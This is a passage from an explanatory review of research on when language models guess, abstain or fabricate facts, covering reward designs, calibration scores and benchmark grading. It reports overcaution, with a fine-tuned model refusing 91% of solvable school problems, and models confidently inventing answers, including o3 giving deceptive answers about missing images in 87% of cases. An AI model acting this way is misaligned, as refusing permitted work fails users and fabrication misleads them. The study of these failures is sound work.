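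Before training, the models refused at most about a fifth of the questions on average. After training, all four refused fewer questions on all three tests, with relative drops of more than 80% in some cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of mathematics problems fell from 30% to 8%.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by, for example, deleting a number the solution needs. Only "I don't know" earned a point on these problems. The table compares models trained on the ordinary problems with models trained on the mixture.

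| Model | Refused, unanswerable word problems (%) | Refused, SelfAware (%) | Correct, solvable school problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and it learned to refuse most such problems only when the share was 30%. Adding unanswerable problems also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points on a small set of competition problems. Faulty training items may explain part of this drop. About 13% of the o3-mini rewrites that the researchers checked did not meet their criteria, so training may have rewarded the models for refusing some solvable problems.

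The SelfAware results are good evidence that habits learned in mathematics training carry over to factual questions, because that training included none. They are weaker evidence that the models learned to distinguish questions they can answer from those they can't. All the solvable test questions were mathematics problems, so a model that refused nearly every factual question, including those it could answer, would have scored just as well.

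Other studies of unanswerable questions mostly support the finding that reasoning training reduces abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested Tülu, an open model, after each stage of post-training and found that the stage with verifiable rewards made it worse at abstaining. It also found no improvement with model size, whereas *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain better.

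When a reasoning model answers an unanswerable question, its chain of thought has often already identified the missing information. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) gives the example of a question about the total cost of a 36-minute payphone call, which gives a price of 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute but no price for the first 16. Models often note the missing price and then give a total anyway. Training on a single unanswerable question made this behavior almost ten times rarer, without changing how well the model detected missing information. This suggests that the model could already abstain and needed little training to do so.

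All of these questions are proxies for questions about rare facts. A model can detect a missing price from the question alone, but to decline a question about a birthday appropriately, it has to assess whether it has stored the date.

### One pair of models, three verdicts

DeepSeek built the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from the same pre-trained model. Three research groups compared them in 2025. One found that R1 hallucinates less, another found that it hallucinates more, and a third found that the main difference is that R1 declines to answer less often.

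*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares how often V3 and R1 abstained on SimpleQA and on FreshQA, a smaller test that includes questions about recent events and questions with false premises. V3 declined 480 questions across the two tests and R1 declined 81. On questions that both attempted, V3 was right 27.5% of the time and R1 34.6%. On questions that only R1 attempted, it was right 11.4% of the time. At one point per correct answer, each of these extra attempts earns 0.11 points on average if errors aren't penalized, but loses 0.77 if each error deducts a point.

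Zeng and colleagues also tested smaller models at each stage of training. The shares below combine both tests and are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention figures. A distilled model is trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, in this case R1.

| Model | Type | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Guessing rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
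| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 25 | 65 | 10 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 33 | 66 | 2 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 9 | 40 | 51 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 11 | 88 | 2 | 98 |
| Skywork-32B | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 10 | 88 | 1 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 10 | 67 | 23 | 74 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 9 | 89 | 2 | 98 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 9 | 89 | 2 | 98 |

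R1 gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions as V3, because better recall offset its extra guessing. At V3's guessing rate, R1 would have been wrong on about 59% of the questions instead of 66%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had no such gain in recall to offset the guessing. After distillation, its wrong answers more than doubled, while its accuracy rose by about 2 points. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this pattern attempt inflation and warn that the apparent gain from such training depends on how a test counts abstentions.

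Part of the drop in abstention may be due to the prompt. The prompt was to give a "best guess" and a confidence score, so a model that guessed was following instructions. The chat models may have declined more often partly because they followed those instructions less closely.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most favourable assessment of R1, which was more accurate than V3 on SimpleQA (28.5% against 23.8%) and TriviaQA (79.0% against 76.8%). The paper treats higher accuracy as less hallucination, but accuracy can also rise when a model guesses more often.

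Li and Ng came to the opposite conclusion. They compared six pairs of models on three tests and found much higher hallucination rates after reasoning training. Two pairs, including V3 and R1, involved large-scale reinforcement learning, and the other four involved distillation. To find the cause, they read 200 cases in which V3 was right and R1 was wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning. Because they read only cases in which R1 did worse, we can't tell from this sample how often reasoning helped.

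The tests differ too much for these results to contradict one another:

| Test | What it asks | Bearing on rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short, obscure facts | Fairly direct |
| PopQA | Facts about entities, many of them obscure | Direct for the least popular entities |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, mostly about well-known subjects | Weak |
| TruthfulQA and HalluQA | Questions that invite common false beliefs, among others | Proxy |
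| HaluEval | Which of two supplied answers is right | Proxy, with no option to decline |
| SelfAware | Factual questions that nobody can answer | Proxy for declining |
| Unanswerable mathematics | Problems with missing or contradictory information | Proxy for declining |

Li and Ng used TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval, none of which concentrates on rare facts. Repeating a popular myth is a different failure from inventing a birthday, because the myth appears many times in the training text. The SimpleQA results are the most relevant to rare facts, and they show that R1 knew or recalled more than V3 and also guessed more. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, contrasts the findings of Yao and colleagues with those of Li and Ng and describes the matter as debated.

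### Which stage of training matters

In the smaller models that Zeng and colleagues tested, almost all of the drop in abstention occurred during distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which a model learns to reproduce example responses and receives no reward. Later reinforcement learning on code or mathematics changed little because the models already almost never abstained. DeepSeek's distillation examples were mostly long chains of reasoning from a version of R1, so the smaller models may simply have learned to always reach an answer, as R1 does.

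Yao and colleagues compared three ways of making a reasoning model: fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy relative to a comparable model without reasoning.

| Training | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA (points) | Change on TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
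| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Distillation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

The researchers conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it. The pattern is consistent, but the comparison has weaknesses. They used released models instead of training their own, so the groups differ in much more than the order of training. One of the four pairs in the first row compares a single model, Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off, which measures the effect of thinking rather than training. The smallest gain on SimpleQA, 0.6 points, could be due to chance.

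Some of the lost accuracy also comes from repetitive or inconsistent reasoning rather than fabrication. DeepMath-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, repeated the same flawed line of thought in 18% of its failures on SimpleQA, compared with 6% for a model trained both ways. In one case it repeated an invented quotation from a television series until it ran out of space, without ever giving an answer. In another 5% of DeepMath-Zero's failures, the final answer did not match its reasoning.

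Yao and colleagues also report that training with one stage alone erased information about uncertainty from the models' internal states. This claim is doubtful because nine of the ten accuracy figures for their uncertainty detector are identical to the models' scores on TriviaQA, which suggests that someone copied the wrong numbers. Their separate calibration check, which like Wei and colleagues' relied on repeated answers, does not have this problem. In that check, calibration improved slightly after the full sequence and worsened after either stage alone.

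Confident errors can appear before any reasoning training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pre-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chat versions on about 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token were 10 to 35 times as common in the chat versions. On PopQA, these errors were most common for entities of low to middling popularity.

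The increase in confident errors partly reflects a general rise in confidence, since confident right answers also became more common. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 3% to 11%, enough to make a rule such as "answer only above 90% confidence" unreliable. When Huang and colleagues gave the pre-trained and chat versions the same plain prompts, the chat versions made fewer confident errors than before but still at least four times as many as the pre-trained versions. Most of the change therefore came from the models' parameters, not the chat format.

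Reinforcement learning can make a model's factual answers more accurate. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct after each stage of post-training. Training on preferred responses made the model refuse more often and make more supported claims. The final stage, with verifiable rewards, raised the share of claims that were supported. This contrasts with the result for Tülu in *AbstentionBench*, but the two papers measure different things. A model can become worse at spotting unanswerable questions while its claims become more accurate.

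### Reinforcement learning that improves recall

Rewarding correct answers can also improve recall if the training questions are factual. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA questions. An answer that exactly matched the reference earned 1 point, a longer answer that contained it earned half a point, and anything else earned nothing. The model's score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct chains of thought raised the TriviaQA score to only 63.8%.

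The model's score on SimpleQA rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a gain that could be due to chance. Its chains of thought grew slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and the researchers did not find them clearly better. Sometimes the model just seemed to guess more accurately after brief reasoning.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) obtained similar gains without chain of thought. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer directly, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They also removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. PopQA accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points, while SimpleQA accuracy changed by less than a point in either direction. Larger models also improved, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions.

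Most of these gains came from facts the models could already produce occasionally and, after training, produced more often. One or two attempts at a question now succeeded about as often as 16 or 32 attempts had before. With 256 attempts, the models without this training did nearly as well as the trained ones.

The models learned most from the hardest questions. Yang and colleagues trained separate models only on questions that the original model had failed 128 times in a row. This produced 83% of the full gain on average, because correct answers still occasionally appeared during training and rewarding them made them more common. SimpleQA seems too hard for small models to learn from in this way, because they so rarely answer correctly that in nearly every group of attempts, all of them receive zero reward.

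In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test of whether training on some facts improves recall of others. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on questions about rare PopQA facts that it could not answer, then tested it on questions about common facts of different kinds that it also could not answer. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 0% to 10%, compared with 1% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 7%. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly training on the model's latest attempts instead of a fixed set of attempts.

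Zhang and colleagues also compared chat and reasoning versions of much larger released models. On PopQA, the chat model V3 scored 43% and the reasoning model R1 scored 51% when asked for only an answer. Both scored 57% when told to work through related facts first. V3 had evidently stored the extra facts but needed instructions to retrieve them, which fits the earlier evidence that thinking helps recall.

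These studies measured accuracy but did not report how often the models declined to answer. Their rewards gave no credit for "I don't know", so the training that improved recall probably also encouraged guessing. Some of the accuracy gain may come from questions the models had previously declined to answer.

### Learning false statements from correct answers

Training on factual questions also reinforces any false statements a model makes while reasoning its way to a right answer, because GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same credit. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured this in six models with up to 30 billion parameters. In their example, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona in its chain of thought, corrects the mistake and then answers correctly, so the reward reinforces the mistake along with the rest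 of the response.

The researchers extracted false statements from rewarded responses and made each one an option in a four-choice question. Over the rest of training, the models' rate of choosing these statements rose by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for false statements about questions that were not in the training set. Models retained statements they had retracted in their chain of thought almost as strongly as those they had not retracted. They also became about 7% less likely to abstain when the false statements came up again.

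After the training step that rewarded the false statements, the models also became much more likely to generate them, not just to choose them in a quiz. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, the same kind that Yang and colleagues' models learned most from. Those models answered without a chain of thought, so they had much less room to make false statements alongside a right answer.

Li and Ng's remedy scores each sentence of the model's reasoning separately. Another model checks the sentence against documents about the question. If the sentence contradicts them, training makes the model less likely to produce it, even when the final answer is right. They report fewer hallucinations and better mathematics scores. However, the method needs reliable documents for each training question, and these are hardest to find for rare facts.

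## Training and grading that reward saying "I don't know"

Rewards that count only correct answers make models decline less often, so since 2025 researchers have tried scoring wrong answers below "I don't know" when training small open models. In the best results, wrong answers to closed-book questions fell by more than half, while right answers fell by only a few points. OpenAI and Google have also released models that guess far less than the ones they replaced.

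### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training used GRPO, which favours attempts that score above the average for the same question. If the model declines a birthday question once and makes up a date once, declining scores above the average of −0.5, so training encourages it. If the model also gives the right date twice, the average rises to 0.25, and training discourages declining. The model therefore learns to decline questions it never gets right and to answer those it often gets right.

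The researchers trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, including Natural Questions. Their headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, is for a model given retrieved documents. The table shows averages over all four tests for models answering without documents. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

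| Model | Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Guessing rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 15 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward for correct answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 19.9 | 33.5 | 47 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 49 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 16 | 79 |
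| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward for correct answers only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 1 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 9.8 | 11.3 | 79 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-valued reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 69 | 16 |

Training with the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 1 point for Llama and 4 for Qwen, compared with the untrained models. The same training with the ordinary reward would have raised accuracy, so accuracy was about 6 points lower for Llama and 10 for Qwen than it would have been with that reward. But wrong answers were 43 points lower for Llama and 58 for Qwen. On Natural Questions, which the researchers did not use for training, Llama was about as accurate as the untrained model (43.8% versus 43.9%), while its wrong answers fell from 49% to 31%.

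The size of the reward for declining is a matter of choice. Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried −0.5 and +0.5, this time with documents supplied. With −1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile above 25% confidence when declining earns −0.5 and above 75% when it earns +0.5, compared with 50% when it earns nothing. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1 point. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points but right answers by another 6, so past a certain point a higher reward removes more right answers than wrong ones.

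### When training pushes too far

GRPO itself can push a model to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) found that most of the groups of attempts that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups, rewarding abstention more than a wrong answer makes the model more likely to abstain. If a model gets a rare fact right in 5% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no right answer about two thirds of the time.

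Declining to answer makes sense when the model so rarely gets the fact right. But the training also stops the model from practising on the hardest questions, from which Yang and colleagues' models learned most. Penalizing wrong answers from the start of training may therefore reduce the gain in recall that reinforcement learning can bring.

One response is to make the reward for declining depend on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trained agents that search the web, first estimates how often a model answers each question correctly. The reward for declining is then

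$$r_{\text{decline}} = (1 - p^*) - P$$

Here *p*\* is the estimated chance of a right answer, with a floor (for example, 5%) and a scaling that its designers call the "courage" factor. *P* is a penalty that they adjust for each batch of training questions. Ignoring *P*, declining earns 0.8 when the estimate is 20% and 0.2 when it is 80%.

The idea is reasonable, but the estimate may go out of date as the model learns. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested a simpler version, which gave a full point for declining any question the original model had failed 256 times. With documents supplied, the net score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to the estimate staying fixed while the model learned.

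### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it then comes to *p*². A model that guesses a random birthday and reports a confidence of 0.3% earns almost exactly zero, while one that claims 90% loses about 0.8. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also still does best by giving its most likely answer.

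The logarithmic score, another common method of grading confidence, lacks this second property. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the score subtracts 0.69 from the reward even when the model accurately reports 50% confidence. The average reward is then 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which would earn 0.

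Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. Accuracy was slightly lower with the new reward (62.1%) than with ordinary reinforcement learning (63.0%), but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 37 points to 3.

The improvement was smaller on six other tests, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40 points for the base model, 46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 21 with the new reward. The new reward improved calibration, which ordinary reinforcement learning usually damages, but with a 21-point gap, the model's confidence is still a poor guide to which of its answers to believe.

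This method doesn't stop a model from making things up, because it doesn't reward declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered wrongly and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Someone still has to choose the confidence level below which the model withholds its answer, and users who see an answer may ignore the confidence figure next to it.

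### Leaving the decision to a separate component

The newest comparison suggests that a separate component may judge answers better than the model that produced them. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried changing the reinforcement learning of Qwen3-14B, which brought no consistent gains. They also trained a small selector to choose which answers to let through, and it did better than a filter based on the model's own confidence. On TriviaQA, the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

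Out of 100 questions, that is roughly 26 right answers instead of 16, with between four and five wrong ones in both cases. But the selector still withheld more than two thirds of the answers on a test that mostly asks about well-known subjects. Terven and colleagues also consider reliable abstention across datasets an unsolved problem.

A selector can work because a model often has unused information about its own ignorance. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no answer or lack the necessary text. It compared each model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to decline, just before the model wrote its first word. The difference between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance in every model, and usually better in the larger model of each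 family. Yet on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers traced the failure to a small set of components, typically about 5% of a model's total. Components in the early layers build up a tendency to answer, and later ones counteract it too weakly. A small classifier that read these components made the right decision 12 percentage points more often than the models did, and it declined answerable questions 2.5 times less often. These questions are only proxies for rare facts, but the result shows that training a model to use a signal it already has can reduce both errors and needless refusals.

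### Equal knowledge, very different guessing

OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, show how far a commercial developer can change how often a model guesses without much changing what it knows. The table gives OpenAI's published SimpleQA results without web search for these models and their predecessors. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Guessing rate (%) |
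|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 89 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 99 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 93 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 87 |

gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI describes as the successor to o4-mini, declined about half the questions, while o4-mini declined about 1%. The newer model was right slightly less often (22% versus 24%) but wrong far less often (26% versus 75%).

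The larger gpt-5-thinking changed much less. Size and reasoning training made it two and a half times as accurate as the mini version, but it gave more wrong answers because it still guessed on almost 90% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

Kalai and colleagues later checked whether the two small models had about the same factual knowledge. In their own run, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of SimpleQA questions and wrong on 20.8%. When told to make its best guess, it was right on 21.8% and wrong on 76.7%. With the same instruction, o4-mini was right on 20.2% and wrong on 79.3%. GPT-5-mini therefore had slightly more factual knowledge than o4-mini, but its accuracy had looked worse because it declined to answer many questions.

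GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it answered without being told to guess, but on only about 9% of the additional ones it answered when told to guess. By declining those, it gave up about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 56 wrong ones.

OpenAI says that reducing hallucinations was one focus of training, including when models rely on their own knowledge, but the system card doesn't describe the reward used on factual questions. It does describe how OpenAI created tasks that the model couldn't complete, by disabling tools, removing images and leaving out necessary information, and then rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't do them. When asked about missing images, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. Similar rewards may have reduced guessing about facts,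 but gpt-5-thinking often guesses on SimpleQA, so what it learned from the impossible tasks seems not to have fully carried over to factual questions.

### Google and OpenAI in 2026

Google's models changed in a similar way some months later. On the first edition of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis measured 56% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's guessing rate was 88% at launch, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. That puts Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate at about 50%.

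Wrong answers thus fell from about 39% of all questions to about 23%, while right answers fell by only 1 point. Either Gemini 3.1 Pro declined almost only questions it would have gotten wrong, or it also had more knowledge, which made up for right answers it withheld.

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% guessing rate comes from version 1.1 of the test, so it isn't directly comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50%. But the change of version probably can't explain such a large difference, because it mainly removed easy questions, and the guessing rate excludes correct answers.

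OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly, so Astra gave at least 45% fewer wrong answers on the test's first edition. xAI's rate also fell, from 64% for Grok 4 when the test launched to 17% for a version of Grok 4.20. That was the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had measured at that point in 2026.

Three competing companies therefore cut guessing sharply within about a year. The scores can't show how they did it, because a three-valued reward, a different instruction in the model's default prompt or better recognition of unfamiliar names could each produce the same numbers.

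### Stating the penalty in the test

Most tests would rank models trained this way lower, which gives developers a reason not to do it. OpenAI's researchers examined ten tests that feature in popular rankings and reported that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but it may be less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing these mainstream tests instead of adding more tests of hallucination. Each question would include instructions explaining how mistakes are graded, which they call an open rubric. For example, the instructions could state that declining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. If wrong answers scored no worse than declining, the instructions would be to make a best guess.

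Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because users differ in how much they mind them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon can change rank depending on the size of the penalty, so a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to decline at a rate that suits it. If the test states the penalty, a single model could in principle do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it declines.

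The researchers tested the effect on four models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. As an example of a method that reduces hallucination, they had each model answer twice and judge whether its answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the response became "I don't know". Each arrow goes from the result without this check to the result with it. The net scores subtract a point for each wrong answer, and the wrong-answer shares are calculated from those scores.

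| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, by 3 to 13 points. A developer that adopted it would fall in an accuracy ranking. With a stated penalty, the check improved every score. It also helped slightly when the instructions said to guess, but in that case the researchers used a different version that picked the better of the two answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for stating penalties than for the claim that one method wins under every rule.

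Models may hold back only when a test warns them. The table partly supports this. Just stating the penalty raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, so both models had been giving guesses they could have withheld. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that does well on their tests could still guess when someone simply asks for a birthday.

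But not all models need the warning, since GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions with no mention of a penalty. The warning also doesn't work well enough when the penalty for mistakes is large. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. With one exception, they declined more as the stated threshold rose, but not by enough.

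The proposal also treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad and leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess 1952". Test designers could match penalties to harm, with a larger penalty for a wrong lift weight limit than for an invented acronym, but they would have to agree on how harmful each error is.

### Lost answers and needless refusals

The coverage a method loses depends on how much the model knows. GPT-5-mini avoided almost ten wrong answers for each right one it gave up. With the consistency check, GPT-5 avoided about four and Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, only about two. An accurate model has fewer errors to remove, and a larger share of the answers it withholds would have been right. Someone who can easily check answers may accept two more wrong ones to get one more right one.

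Fine-tuning, rather than penalties, caused the worst over-refusal. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested their trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had solved 83% of the problems, but the one fine-tuned to say "I don't know" solved 2% and declined 91%. It had apparently learned to repeat the phrase without learning to recognize what it knew. The model trained with the three-valued reward solved 85% and declined only 3%.

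Other results on over-refusal are encouraging but come from small models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing, and reports that the model maintained its performance on answerable ones. Tests for over-refusal need both answerable and unanswerable questions from the same subject area, and Song and colleagues' test of factual questions lacked this mix.

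### Long answers

A model that gets a fact right in a one-line answer may still get it wrong in a longer one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on about 3,000 facts, half of them from little-viewed Wikipedia pages. Each model answered every question twice, once by itself and once as part of a request for five related facts. The two answers were both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of the facts. Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time.

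In the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth. Some of that drop may be because harder facts came later, but errors also tended to follow errors. After three wrong facts in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time. A model that declines well on single questions could therefore still make up facts in the middle of a biography, where it would have to leave out a date rather than answer "I don't know".

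Results for the GPT-5 family suggest that the gains can carry over to long answers. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of false claims in long answers, appears to show rates of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 37.7% for o4-mini on biographies, an even larger improvement than on SimpleQA. But a rate per claim doesn't account for how much each model wrote, and a model can lower its rate by leaving out obscure facts.

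In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward given only when every sentence of a long answer was supported. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%. However, the answers covered less of what the questions asked for (the score fell from 0.46 to 0.33), and the average number of factual sentences fell from 16 to 12. If each sentence is equally likely to be wrong, the shorter length alone would raise the share to about 32%, roughly half of the improvement.

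Wang and colleagues then added a reward for covering a checklist of points that a good answer needs. Half of the new reward depended on support, 40% on the checklist and 10% on whether another model preferred the answer to the original one. Coverage rose to 0.50, above the untrained model's, but only 27% of answers were fully supported. When the models wrote biographies from memory, almost all of the biographies contained unsupported statements, whichever reward was used. The researchers attribute this to what the models know about the people, which this training does not change.
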